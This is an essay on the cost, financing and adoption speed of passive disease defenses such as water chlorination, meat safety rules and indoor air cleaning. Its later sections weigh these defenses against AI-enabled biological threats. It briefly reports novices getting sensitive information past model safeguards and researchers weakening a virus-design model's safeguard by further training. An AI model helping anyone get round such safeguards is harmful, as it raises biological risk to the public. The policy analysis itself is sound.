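In 1915, chlorinating a large American city's water cost about 40 cents per resident per year in today's money. Raising a classroom from 2 to 8 equivalent air changes per hour (eACH) costs roughly $12 to $33 per occupant per year. Cities disinfect their water, but few buildings disinfect their air. A rich country can afford either, so price alone doesn't explain the difference, and who pays matters at least as much.

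### The return on clean water

Cutler and Miller calculated their return of $23 per dollar for an average large city in 1915, using deliberately high costs. The city's entire waterworks, including pipes and reservoirs, was worth just under $300 million in 2003 dollars. They counted all of it as a cost of disease prevention and assumed the city would have to rebuild it every ten years, which comes to $30 million a year.

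They estimated that filters and chlorine together cut deaths by 13%, or 1,484 a year. They assumed that each person saved would have died at 27 and instead lived another 39 years. That makes about 58,000 life-years, at about $500 each (about $900 in 2025 dollars). They valued a life-year at $11,723, far below the modern figure of about $100,000, because Americans were much poorer then. The total benefit is about $680 million, or 23 times the cost, with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 40.

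The return is proportional to the number of deaths prevented, so later corrections to the mortality figures lower it. The table changes only the assumed reduction in deaths.

| Estimated cut in all deaths | Return per dollar | Cost per life-year (2003 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 13%, as first published | $23 | $500 |
| 12%, with copying errors corrected | $21 | $560 |
| 8%, with populations interpolated between censuses | $14 | $840 |
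| 2.3% to 4.1%, Anderson and colleagues | $4 to $7 | $1,600 to $2,900 |
| 0.8%, counting only typhoid | $1.40 | $8,400 |

The estimates by Anderson and colleagues are not statistically significant, so they are also compatible with zero return. But both teams agree that filters prevented typhoid, and that benefit alone roughly covers the estimated cost, which is almost certainly too high. A filter plant costs much less than a whole waterworks, and if the waterworks lasted 40 years instead of ten, every return in the table would be four times as large. The $30 million seems to leave out interest and running costs, which would lower the returns. The $23 figure is no longer reliable, but filtration very probably paid for itself.

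Chlorine was far cheaper, with a running cost that Cutler and Miller put at $150,000 to $200,000 a year for a big city, in 2003 dollars. At the value they put on a year of life, it would have paid for itself by saving one 27-year-old every two or three years. No study of city death rates could detect an effect that small, so the failure to find a benefit from chlorine is weak evidence that it wasn't worth buying.

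### Official estimates for water and meat rules

According to EPA, US law does not let the agency weigh costs against benefits when it sets a treatment requirement for *Cryptosporidium*. It can still keep costs down by aiming the requirement at the riskiest water. EPA's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations* (2006) sorts systems that filter their water into four categories by how much of the parasite is in their source water. Most fall into the lowest category and need no extra treatment. Small systems can start with a cheaper test for *E. coli* and test for the parasite only if *E. coli* levels are high.

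The 2002 rule for smaller systems cost an estimated $39.5 million a year, according to Water & Wastes Digest's *Cryptosporidium Standards Strengthened For Small Drinking Water Systems*. The average household would pay $6.24 a year, about $11 in 2025 dollars, and 90% would pay less than $15. If each illness costs $500 in medical care and lost work, the rule breaks even by preventing 79,000 illnesses a year. That is about one illness a year for every 80 households covered, or the equivalent of preventing an outbreak the size of Milwaukee's every five years.

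The government did publish a comparison of costs and benefits for meat. According to GAO's *Pathogen Reduction* (1996), a review by Congress's auditors, the 1996 rule that made hazard analysis compulsory in meat and poultry plants would cost industry $969 million to $1.156 billion over 20 years and the government $56.5 million. The health benefits would be $7.13 billion to $26.59 billion, or roughly 6 to 26 times the total cost.

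Those benefits depend on the rule eliminating four kinds of microbe from the plants, which was unlikely with raw meat. Economists at the USDA Economic Research Service assumed a more modest 20% reduction in contamination and illness, and estimated benefits of at least $1.9 billion, about one and a half times the cost. Their highest estimate, as the agency later reported, was $171.8 billion in 1995 dollars, 90 times the lowest. With a range that wide, the official ratio mostly reflects what the analysts assumed about effectiveness and the value of avoiding a death.

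The cost to shoppers was small. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Managing for Safer Food* estimated that the rule raised prices by 0.4 cents a pound for poultry and 1.2 cents for beef. Someone who ate 100 pounds of each in a year would pay an extra $1.60.

### What American waterworks still need

Keeping an old defense running can cost more than starting it. EPA estimates that US drinking water systems need $625 billion over 20 years. That figure is in 2021 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Appropriations for U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) Water Infrastructure Programs* (2026). In 2025 dollars, it is about $745 billion. Pipes account for $423 billion of the $625 billion and treatment for $107 billion, so killing microbes is a fairly small part of the cost of delivering safe water.

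The American Water Works Association's *Beyond the Replacement Era* (2025) gives a much larger figure, $2.1 trillion to $2.4 trillion from 2026 to 2050 in 2025 dollars. This figure covers five more years and adds costs such as cybersecurity and protection against natural disasters. It also comes from the water utilities' own association, which lobbies for federal loans. The association estimates that utilities invest $33.6 billion a year and need to invest $90.2 billion.

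Customers will probably pay most of this. NAWC, a trade group for private water companies, expects federal money to cover only 10% of the 20-year need (*Limited Federal Funding = Customers as Primary Funder of Critical Water Infrastructure Investments*, 2025). The 2021 infrastructure law provided $10.2 billion for water and sewage programs in fiscal year 2026, more than three times the regular $3.0 billion, but that was its last year. The American Water Works Association estimates that if customers closed the whole gap, the average household's water bill would rise from $429 in 2025 to $969 in 2050, before inflation.

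A defense that protects everyone without any effort on their part can still be hard for some people to afford. A water bill, for example, takes a larger share of a poor family's income than a rich one's. In testimony to Congress, Olson (2026) cited an EPA finding that between 12.1 million and 19.2 million households already lack affordable water services.

### Cleaning the air in a classroom

In 2022 and 2023, 1Day Sooner and Rethink Priorities collected prices for cleaning the air in a 70-square-meter room. With a ceiling a little under three meters high, the room has the same volume as the 200-cubic-meter classroom in the transmission models.

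| Method | Installation | eACH this provides | Quoted cost per eACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ventilation system | $6,000 | 5 to 7 | about $135 |
| Portable HEPA cleaners | $1,000 to $1,500 | 4 to 6 | about $110 |
| Upper-room ultraviolet | $1,500 to $2,500 | 8 to 12 | about $14 |
| Far-UVC | $2,500 to $5,000 | 10 | $15 to $46 |

The last column is probably closer to a yearly cost. It can't be the installation price divided by the eACH, which would be about $1,000 for ventilation and $200 for upper-room ultraviolet. The $14 comes from a hospital room where the lamps were calculated to provide up to 24 eACH, so a school would probably pay more.

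A worked example gives a fairer comparison. Raising the classroom from 2 to 8 eACH takes another 1,200 cubic meters of clean air an hour. Suppose prices rise in proportion to the clean air supplied, and a new ventilation system must provide all 8 air changes because it replaces the old one. The room is in use for six hours a day, 180 days a year. Ventilation equipment lasts 20 years, upper-room fixtures last ten, and air cleaners and far-UVC lamps last five.

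Ventilation uses the most energy because the school has to heat the extra outdoor air. Warming 1,200 cubic meters an hour by 15 °C takes 6 kilowatts. Over 600 hours of cold weather, with heat at 5 cents a kilowatt-hour, this costs $180 a year, and stronger fans add about $80. Three portable air cleaners need perhaps $240 of new filters and $30 of electricity a year. Either kind of lamp uses about $10 of electricity a year, and $100 is a reasonable allowance for upkeep and a yearly check of the light.

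| Method | Installation | Running cost per year | Yearly total, including replacement | Per person (21 people) | Per added eACH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilation | $8,000 | $260 | $660 | $31 | $110 |
| Portable HEPA cleaners | $1,500 | $270 | $570 | $27 | $95 |
| Upper-room ultraviolet | $1,200 | $110 | $230 | $11 | $38 |
| Far-UVC | $2,250 | $110 | $560 | $27 | $93 |

These costs are in 2023 dollars, and 2025 prices would be about 6% higher. Upper-room ultraviolet is clearly the cheapest where the ceiling is high enough. The cost ranking of the other three depends on the assumptions. With electric heating at 15 cents a kilowatt-hour, ventilation would cost about $1,020 a year. If the teacher could tolerate the air cleaners only at half speed, the school would need six of them, and the cost would nearly double. If far-UVC lamps fell to half their 2023 price, their total would drop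 to about $335.

The four methods also have somewhat different benefits. Filters remove smoke and dust as well as microbes, whereas ultraviolet light doesn't remove smoke or dust. Better filters in existing ducts may be cheaper than any of the four. In one model that 1Day Sooner and Rethink Priorities cite, MERV-13 or MERV-14 filters cost $156 a year and were nearly as effective against influenza as HEPA filters costing $352.

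Whether these defenses are worth their cost depends on how many infections they prevent. If a child gives off 25 quanta an hour, the Wells-Riley equation predicts 3.4 infections among the other 20 people at 2 eACH and 0.9 at 8 eACH. If that happened one day a year, the upgrade would cost $90 to $260 per infection prevented. If the true effect were a fifth as large, which the care home trials make plausible, the cost would be about $460 to $1,320.

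### Fitting out a whole country

1Day Sooner and Rethink Priorities estimate that upgrading the air in all US commercial buildings would cost about $214 billion. They extrapolated from public schools, where experts estimated in interviews that better ventilation would cost $6,000 per classroom, or $15 billion for all 2.5 million classrooms. Public schools occupy about 7% of commercial floor space, so the total is $15 billion divided by 0.07.

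This estimate assumes that a square meter of shop, hospital or warehouse costs as much to upgrade as a square meter of classroom. It leaves out homes, and it leaves out energy, which one expert thought would rise by 15% to 20% in a school running at 10 eACH. On the other hand, it uses the price of the most expensive method. Upper-room lamps at $2,000 per 70 square meters would bring the total down to about $71 billion, if every building had room for them. *Air Safety to Combat Global Catastrophic Biorisks* (1Day Sooner and Rethink Priorities, revised version) calls parts of the earlier report misleading or "mathematically underspecified", so the $214 billion figure is best read as probably hundreds of billions, possibly less.

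RAND's smaller proposal, 10 million portable air cleaners for vital workplaces, would cost much less, about $5 billion at $500 each. But the cleaners would protect workers only if the workers also wore respirators.

To justify the $214 billion, 1Day Sooner and Rethink Priorities argue that Covid-19 cost the United States at least $10 trillion, so cutting the risk of a pandemic twice as bad by 1% would be worth $200 billion. That is right only if the 1% means one percentage point, or if the pandemic is otherwise certain to happen. If it instead has a 10% chance of happening while the equipment lasts, the expected loss is $2 trillion, and the program has to prevent about 11% of that, rather than 1%, to break even. That is still plausible if air cleaning reduces transmission by anything like the modeled 30% to 75%, and fewer ordinary colds would add to the benefit.

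### What Americans already pay for fire safety

Fire costs the United States about 2% of GDP, according to an estimate reported in Works in Progress. Only 17% of that is losses, including deaths valued at $9.6 million each. The other 83%, or $273 billion in 2014, pays for protection. Fire departments account for $40 billion of it, and most of the remaining $233 billion goes into making buildings and products safer. Americans spend more on these safety measures each year than the estimated one-time cost of cleaning the air in commercial buildings.

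The table compares yearly costs per person in 2025 dollars.

| Defense | Yearly cost per person |
|---|---|
| Chlorine in a large city, 1915 | $0.40 |
| Hazard analysis in meat and poultry plants, 1996 | $0.80 to $0.95 |
| *Cryptosporidium* rule for small water systems, 2002 | $4.50 per person served |
| Investment that US water treatment plants need now | $19 |
| Classroom air raised from 2 to 8 eACH | $12 to $33 per occupant |
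| Air in all US commercial buildings, installation only, over 20 years | $34 |
| Fire protection, 2014 | $1,160 |

The fire figure is crude because, for example, it assumes that fire safety makes up 12% of the cost of every nonresidential building. It also doesn't show that people would choose to spend this much, since building codes require much of the spending and the cost is hidden in rents and prices. Still, it shows that a country can pay a very large amount for passive protection when the law spreads the cost over every building and several generations of construction.

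### Who pays and who gains

A water utility can charge everyone it protects, so it can borrow against their future bills. The Congressional Research Service reports that about $60 million in federal subsidy was expected to support $6.5 billion in loans to water projects in fiscal year 2025. Similar loans would do less for cleaner indoor air, because the owner of an office building can't bill everyone the air protects and would lack that income to repay them.

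Meat plants can't bill the people they keep healthy either, but the 1996 rule applied to their competitors too, so they could all raise prices. The rule would burden plants with annual sales under $2.5 million the most, according to GAO's *Analysis of HACCP Costs and Benefits*, because a written safety plan costs a small plant nearly as much as it costs a large one, and the small plant has to spread that cost over far less meat.

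Clean air in offices and shops has neither advantage. Suppose an office's air cleaners cost $570 a year and prevent three infections a year among its staff. Each infection would have cost the employer $150 in lost work and the worker $200 in suffering and medicine, and would have led to one more infection outside the office, costing $350. The total benefit is $2,100, but the employer gets only $450 of it, so the employer loses money by buying the air cleaners. A landlord would get none of the benefit unless tenants paid more rent for cleaner air.

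A private buyer has even less reason to pay for protection against a pandemic. Lamps in one office barely change the national reproduction number, so the owner can't prevent a pandemic by buying them, and benefits from everyone else's lamps either way. Owners have more reason to buy fire sprinklers, which protect their own buildings and can earn them a discount from the insurer that would have to pay for fire damage. A property insurer doesn't have the same reason to discount lamps, because it pays nothing when tenants catch influenza.

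Governments can close this gap by requiring clean air, paying for it, or buying it for their own schools and offices first. So far they have offered little money. The American Pandemic Preparedness Plan proposed $3.1 billion for protective equipment and building improvements combined, less than 2% of the $214 billion estimate, and it did not pass. 1Day Sooner and Rethink Priorities also suggest an advance market commitment for far-UVC lamps built from LEDs, which could be much cheaper than today's gas-filled lamps. A government or charity would promise to buy the lamps once somebody can make them to a set standard. The two groups' "extremely rough" guess is that the LED lamps would take about five years of research and another five to reach the market.

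## Whether passive defenses can keep pace with AI-enabled biological threats

AI companies release new models every few months, while LED far-UVC lamps may need ten years to reach the market. Leading models already answer practical virology questions better than virologists. But in the largest laboratory trial so far, models from mid-2025 gave beginners little measurable help with the physical work. How much time is left to install passive defenses depends partly on which of these results better predicts what an attacker could do.

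### Written tests and laboratory work

The Virology Capabilities Test, developed by the research organization SecureBio, is one of the most common tests of AI models' biological knowledge. Its questions are about solving practical problems in virology experiments and exclude openly hazardous material. SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test has similar questions about pathogens that experts consider especially open to misuse.

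| Test | AI model | Model's score | Experts' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology, all questions | Best model in the original 2025 study | 43.8% | 22.1% |
| Virology, all questions | Early version of GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 52.0% | all lower than the model's |
| Virology, questions without images | Beam, November 2026 | 52% | 21.1% |
| Human pathogens | Early version of GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 64.7% | all lower than the model's |
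| Human pathogens | Beam, November 2026 | 61% | 31% |

The 2025 scores come from *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026). The GPT-5.5 scores come from SecureBio, and the Beam scores come from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The best score on the full virology test rose by only about eight percentage points between the 2025 study and April 2026, but models already scored well above the experts at the start.

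AI companies rely heavily on tests like these. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that question-and-answer tests made up about 40% of Anthropic's published biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. These tests make models easy to compare, but a high score doesn't show that a person using the model could carry out the work.

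AI greatly improves beginners' performance on computer-based biology tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 beginners problems from eight biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those using AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9), and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often did better on their own, so the participants were not getting the most out of them. About 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The sample was small, though, and only ten people took the written tests.

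Results from a real laboratory were much less dramatic. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use the internet either alone or with leading AI models whose safety filters were switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that stood in for parts of a virology project. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group.

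Only nine people finished, so the trial couldn't rule out a large effect in either direction. The confidence interval runs from AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters to raising it 2.6-fold. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though this estimate is also compatible with no effect. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. But the models often gave wrong details on one of the harder tasks, and both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource.

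These models are now more than a year old. Chan and colleagues cite a later analysis arguing that researchers overestimate hands-on skill as a barrier. They also describe three experiments in which a laboratory robot ran successfully on instructions written by an OpenAI model. If robots take over more of the physical work, beginners' lack of laboratory skill will protect the public less.

### AI-designed viruses and faster design

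Researchers have used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked when built. The developers of one of the AI models had left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of its training data. Gavi's *AI-designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* reports that the model did poorly on proteins from human viruses as a result. Chan and colleagues report that other researchers later weakened this safeguard by training the model further, so it may not last.

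Nobody has yet published a study in which AI designed a new human pathogen and a laboratory showed that it worked. Designing a virus that works in bacteria falls far short of designing one that spreads among people.

Biological design is getting cheaper. Kaelber, who uses AI in his own bioengineering research, gives the example of proteins that attach to a chosen target. About one design in a thousand worked in 2022, compared with about half in 2025, so teams have far fewer to test. He expects the required team size and budget to keep falling. But he thinks AI can't invent entirely new viruses, and that attackers will still need supplies that only the biology industry provides. In his view, the near-term threat is much like that from natural pandemics and older weapons programs, which suggests that defenses against familiar viruses would still be useful.

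### The cases Anthropic disclosed

Evidence of actual misuse is harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which people used Claude for biological work that could support weapons development. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim they meant harm. Similar research can also lead to vaccines and medicines.

The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* refers to "several potential plots", which goes further than the evidence. It also reports that Anthropic couldn't tell whether the research was legitimate. The cases show that trained scientists want to use AI for sensitive work and that some will go to considerable trouble to get access. In one case, the operator returned within days after Anthropic banned the accounts. In another, safety filters limited the user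 to the company's weakest models. The cases don't show how much the AI sped up anyone's research.

Tests of Anthropic's 2025 models clearly showed that they couldn't give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous research, but the company says it can no longer give that assurance about its current models. *GPT-5.6 August Update* puts two of OpenAI's August 2026 models in the company's "High" category for biological and chemical capability. Both companies added safeguards as a precaution, though neither has shown that its models would make an attack succeed.

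### What still slows attackers

An attacker can't use a design without materials, equipment and practice. Companies that make DNA to order can check the sequence and the customer, as Gavi notes, and research institutions can control access to dangerous material.

Sequence checks work best on DNA that resembles a known danger, so they may miss a new one. Feldman and Feldman (2025), in *Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons*, tested three AI tools that might help by predicting whether a viral protein attaches to human cells. The tools missed between four and six of 13 known attachments. They conclude that governments should prepare to develop and manufacture medicines much faster. They don't discuss passive defenses, but their argument supports those too, because protection that works without recognizing a dangerous design is more valuable if nobody can reliably recognize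 one in advance.

These barriers matter most for a beginner working alone. A trained virologist with a laboratory already has the skills that most participants in the 2025 trial lacked, and no comparable trial seems to have tested how much AI helps experienced people with laboratory work. Chan and colleagues expect states and other well-equipped groups to gain relatively less from AI, but point out that even a modest gain could matter more in their hands.

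### How long earlier defenses took to spread

The table brings together the adoption dates for the main American passive defenses. The years in brackets count from first use.

| Defense and where | First use | About half coverage | Nearly full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorination, 25 large cities | 1908 | 1913 (5 years) | 1923 (15 years) |
| Filtration, the same 25 cities | 1893, in Lawrence | 1923 (30 years) | not by 1940 |
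| Pasteurized milk, cities over 100,000 people | 1891 | mid-1910s in New York (about 24 years) | mid-1920s (about 35 years) |
| Hazard analysis, meat and poultry plants | 1960s, for astronauts' food | unknown | 2000 (30 to 40 years) |
| Rule of 30 cubic feet of air a minute per person, states | 1895 | 1925 (30 years) | never |
| Upper-room ultraviolet, schools | 1937 | never | never |

The rows don't measure quite the same thing. The ventilation row counts states that had a rule, whether or not buildings complied, and the milk row starts with the first pasteurization equipment rather than with proof that it saved lives. The table also leaves out small towns, where chlorination and pasteurization took decades longer.

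Lags of this length are normal for new technologies. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. It found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average. Newer technologies spread faster, with lags ranging from over a century for steam and motor ships to under ten years for the internet.

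The 45-year figure covers only the time until a country adopts a technology, which may be long before most of its people have it. In later work, Comin and Martí Mestieri found that poor countries had been catching up in how soon they adopted new technologies but falling behind in how intensively they used them. Similarly, a state can adopt a ventilation rule decades before its old buildings meet it.

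The trend toward faster adoption may not help air cleaning much either. People who buy a mobile phone or an internet connection get an obvious benefit the same day, but someone who buys an air cleaner may never know which infections it prevented.

#### Two biases in the comparison

Lists of passive defenses are likely to start with the ones that became universal, such as chlorine and pasteurization, which are famous because they succeeded. Nobody keeps a list of the defenses that towns tried and dropped. The typical lag for a promising new defense is therefore probably longer than the table's first rows suggest, and many will never reach half coverage. Both air defenses in the table stalled or went backward, and they are probably a better guide to air cleaning than chlorine is.

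The other bias makes the lags look too long, because most adopters had no deadline. A city council that put off buying filters in 1900 could expect about as much typhoid the next year. Governments have moved much faster when frightened. Mexico extended chlorination to 22 million people in at most 18 months, and Chicago ordered dealers to pasteurize the last 15% of its milk during a polio scare. But Mexico already had the pipes and Chicago's dealers already had pasteurizers, so these examples show only how fast a government can finish a job already begun.

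Nobody knows how soon passive defenses against AI-enabled biological threats will be needed. In the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) consider it plausible that developers will build very powerful AI by 2030. That isn't a forecast of a biological attack, but if the danger becomes severe around then, water chlorination in large cities is the only passive defense that has ever reached half coverage in about the time that remains.

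#### What the old rates would mean for air

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the last holdouts adopt them. The logistic is the simplest such curve, and on it the ratio of adopters to non-adopters grows by the same percentage every year.

At the end of 1908, one of the 25 cities was chlorinating its water and 24 were not. Five years later, 14 were and 11 were not, so the ratio of cities with chlorination to cities without it had roughly doubled every year. For filtration, the ratio rose about 15% a year, from 2:23 at the end of 1904 to 14:11 at the end of 1923. Suppose the ratio for good air cleaning grew at one of these rates.

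| Share of places covered at the start | Time to reach half at chlorine's rate | Time to reach half at filtration's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 years | 33 years |
| 10% | 3 years | 16 years |

Half coverage may not be enough. With an R0 of 3 and a defense that cuts transmission by 80%, 83% coverage is needed to keep an outbreak from growing, which would take another two years at chlorine's rate or 11 at filtration's. Air cleaning has millions of separate buyers, so chlorine's rate is almost certainly too optimistic without a law or a great deal of public money. Starting from 10% coverage instead of 1% would save three or four years at chlorine's rate and 17 at filtration's.

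### The debate over pace

Scharfman and Strahle state the pessimistic case most plainly. They argue that AI scales offense much faster than defense because AI laboratory assistance and design tools might improve as quickly as computer chips have, while physical infrastructure improves more slowly. They still call the problem of building defenses highly tractable and want many more people to work on it.

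The best argument that passive defenses can keep pace is that they don't have to improve every time AI does. Air cleaning has to reach a certain coverage and stay there. If the R0 of the worst plausible pathogen doubled from 3 to 6, the cut in transmission needed to stop its spread would rise from 67% to 83%. That would be much harder to achieve, perhaps too hard for air cleaning alone, but the requirement wouldn't grow without limit as AI improved.

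Much depends on when an attack is likely. If the chance of a serious attack were 1% every year, a program that took 15 years would have an 86% chance of finishing before one occurred. If the chance started at 1% and doubled every year, the chance of an attack would be 28% within five years and 82% within seven. These numbers are invented, but they show that the pessimists' argument depends on the yearly risk rising steeply. Rising test scores can't establish that, and nobody has measured how fast the risk is rising.

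#### Everyday benefits

Some advocates of clean air think air-cleaning equipment will become common only if it is useful in years without a pandemic. Few building owners will buy it for a pandemic that may never come, but they might buy it to reduce colds and absences. With regular sales, factories would also stay open, installers would learn the work, products would improve, and people would get used to them. If even 10% of rooms had good equipment, a country could add more from there in an emergency. Intercept, the $500 million fund, takes a similar approach by presenting air cleaning as a way to end everyday respiratory infections.

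History partly supports this view, since cities bought filters and chlorine to stop typhoid, not to prepare for unknown diseases. But those cities could see the benefit by counting typhoid deaths before and after. The care home trials have found no comparable drop in respiratory infections, and an employer who prevents infections gets only part of the benefit. Supporters can argue that those trials cleaned too little air, but everyday health is a weak selling point until a better trial finds a benefit large enough for a school or employer to notice.

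#### Stockpiles for vital workplaces

A government could instead aim to protect only the workers everyone else depends on. The RAND study's stockpile of respirators and 10 million portable air cleaners would protect about 16 million people, roughly 5% of Americans, and a government could buy most of it within a few years. This plan fits a short deadline much better than a new building code.

A stockpile's main weakness is that equipment in a warehouse protects nobody until officials notice the outbreak, decide to act and deliver it, so it does nothing early in a silent outbreak, when passive defenses have their greatest advantage. Mask makers needed many months to increase production in 2020, and makers of air cleaners could face the same problem if a government bought one large batch and then stopped ordering. Workers would also have to set up unfamiliar machines during an emergency. A stockpile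 can provide time to start a wider program, but it can replace one only if most people can stay at home and essential workers keep their respirators on.

#### The gap before dangerous AI spreads

Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that governments can't keep a given AI capability scarce for long. The first model to have it may be very expensive to train, but the cost of matching that model then falls quickly, and within a couple of years the capability may be available on a gaming computer. Stopping its spread would require increasingly intrusive controls. She proposes using the time between the first such model and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", during which society can see what is coming and prepare.

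Her proposal is part of a broader approach that *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls adaptation, which means reducing the harm expected from an AI capability once it has spread to a given extent. Water treatment and clean air fit this definition because they reduce the harm from an outbreak whether or not AI played a part in it.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, puts the gap at a few months at most. That is long enough to order respirators but not to refit buildings. Toner concedes that the gap may be too short or the necessary changes too hard. Her examples for biology, which she offers only as a sketch, are DNA screening, vaccines, protective equipment and disease monitoring, none of which involves buildings.

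She suggests lengthening the buffer by delaying the release of some models and forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier. Forecasting probably matters more for passive defenses, because a delay of a year or two wouldn't cover even chlorine's five-year lag. Builders would therefore have to start before any model had the dangerous capability.

#### Friction on the attacker's side

Kapoor and Narayanan are best known for arguing that AI will change the economy slowly, because companies need time to build products and reorganize their work. They don't extend this argument to attackers, who can skip these steps. They expect the need for materials, specialized equipment and practical know-how to slow attackers instead. Governments could add to these obstacles now by screening DNA orders better, tracking dangerous materials and having trusted experts look for gaps.

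This is a good argument about beginners, and the 2025 laboratory trial supports it. It is less reassuring about people like the scientists in the Anthropic cases, who presumably already had equipment and training. Friction can also hinder defense more than attack. If it stops 99 out of 100 attackers and 99 out of 100 building owners, one attacker still gets through and almost everyone is unprotected.

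Kapoor and Narayanan also explain that governments have neglected this kind of preparation because it needs money and cooperation from many agencies, whereas a president can act alone to restrict a few AI companies. Passive defenses against airborne pathogens are an extreme case because they also need cooperation from millions of building owners.

### Which steps AI could shorten

Shah and colleagues list "societal readiness," or using AI to strengthen society's defenses, among the ways to limit misuse. Their example is using AI to patch software quickly. Buildings are harder to upgrade than software, but AI could still speed up some of the work.

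Design is the most promising step. AI might help engineers find better materials for LED far-UVC lamps, or simulate a room's airflow to work out where the lamps should go. If AI halved the estimated five years of research on LED lamps, they would reach the market in seven and a half years instead of ten. It could also help choose which buildings to treat first by finding the most crowded, worst-ventilated rooms.

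AI can speed up only some parts of testing. It can run simulations and analyze data quickly, and robots might measure how well a lamp inactivates hundreds of microbes. But a trial that counts infections has to last long enough for people to catch them. The English filter trial took three winters, and more computing would not have shortened the wait between them. AI could shorten the planning and analysis, and might find a trial design that needs fewer buildings.

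**Setting standards** involves a lot of drafting and reading evidence, which AI can already speed up. Two American food rules show how much time this might save.

| Stage | Hazard analysis for meat and poultry | Hazard controls in food factories |
|---|---|---|
| Outbreak to new law | none needed | 4.3 years |
| Writing and approving the rule | 3.5 years | 4.7 years |
| Time for companies to comply | 3.5 years | 3 years |
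| Total | 7 years | 12 years |

If AI had eliminated the second stage, the totals would have been three and a half years and a little over seven. In practice AI would have saved less time than that, because much of the second stage was political review, public comment and lawsuits, not writing. ASHRAE's committee wrote Standard 241 in under four months without today's AI, and adoption has been the slow part.

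Installation requires manual labor. If a crew could fit out one commercial building a week for 50 weeks a year, finishing all 5.9 million in five years would take about 24,000 crews. A large country could train that many, but only if it gave them steady work, and fitting out homes would take many more crews. AI can schedule the crews and order the parts, but it can't help much more until robots can do the wiring.

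**Financing** passive defenses is slow mainly because the people who would pay are not the ones who would benefit. AI can estimate costs and fill in loan applications, but it can't give a landlord a reason to spend money on protecting strangers. If AI makes a country much richer, its government may find the money more easily, but it would still have to decide to spend it.

Getting consent may be the hardest step to speed up. Dairy farmers around Chicago fought tuberculosis testing for years, and they understood what it would cost them. Parents will want to know whether a lamp that shines on their children all day is safe. AI can help answer their questions, but nobody has ten years of safety data yet.
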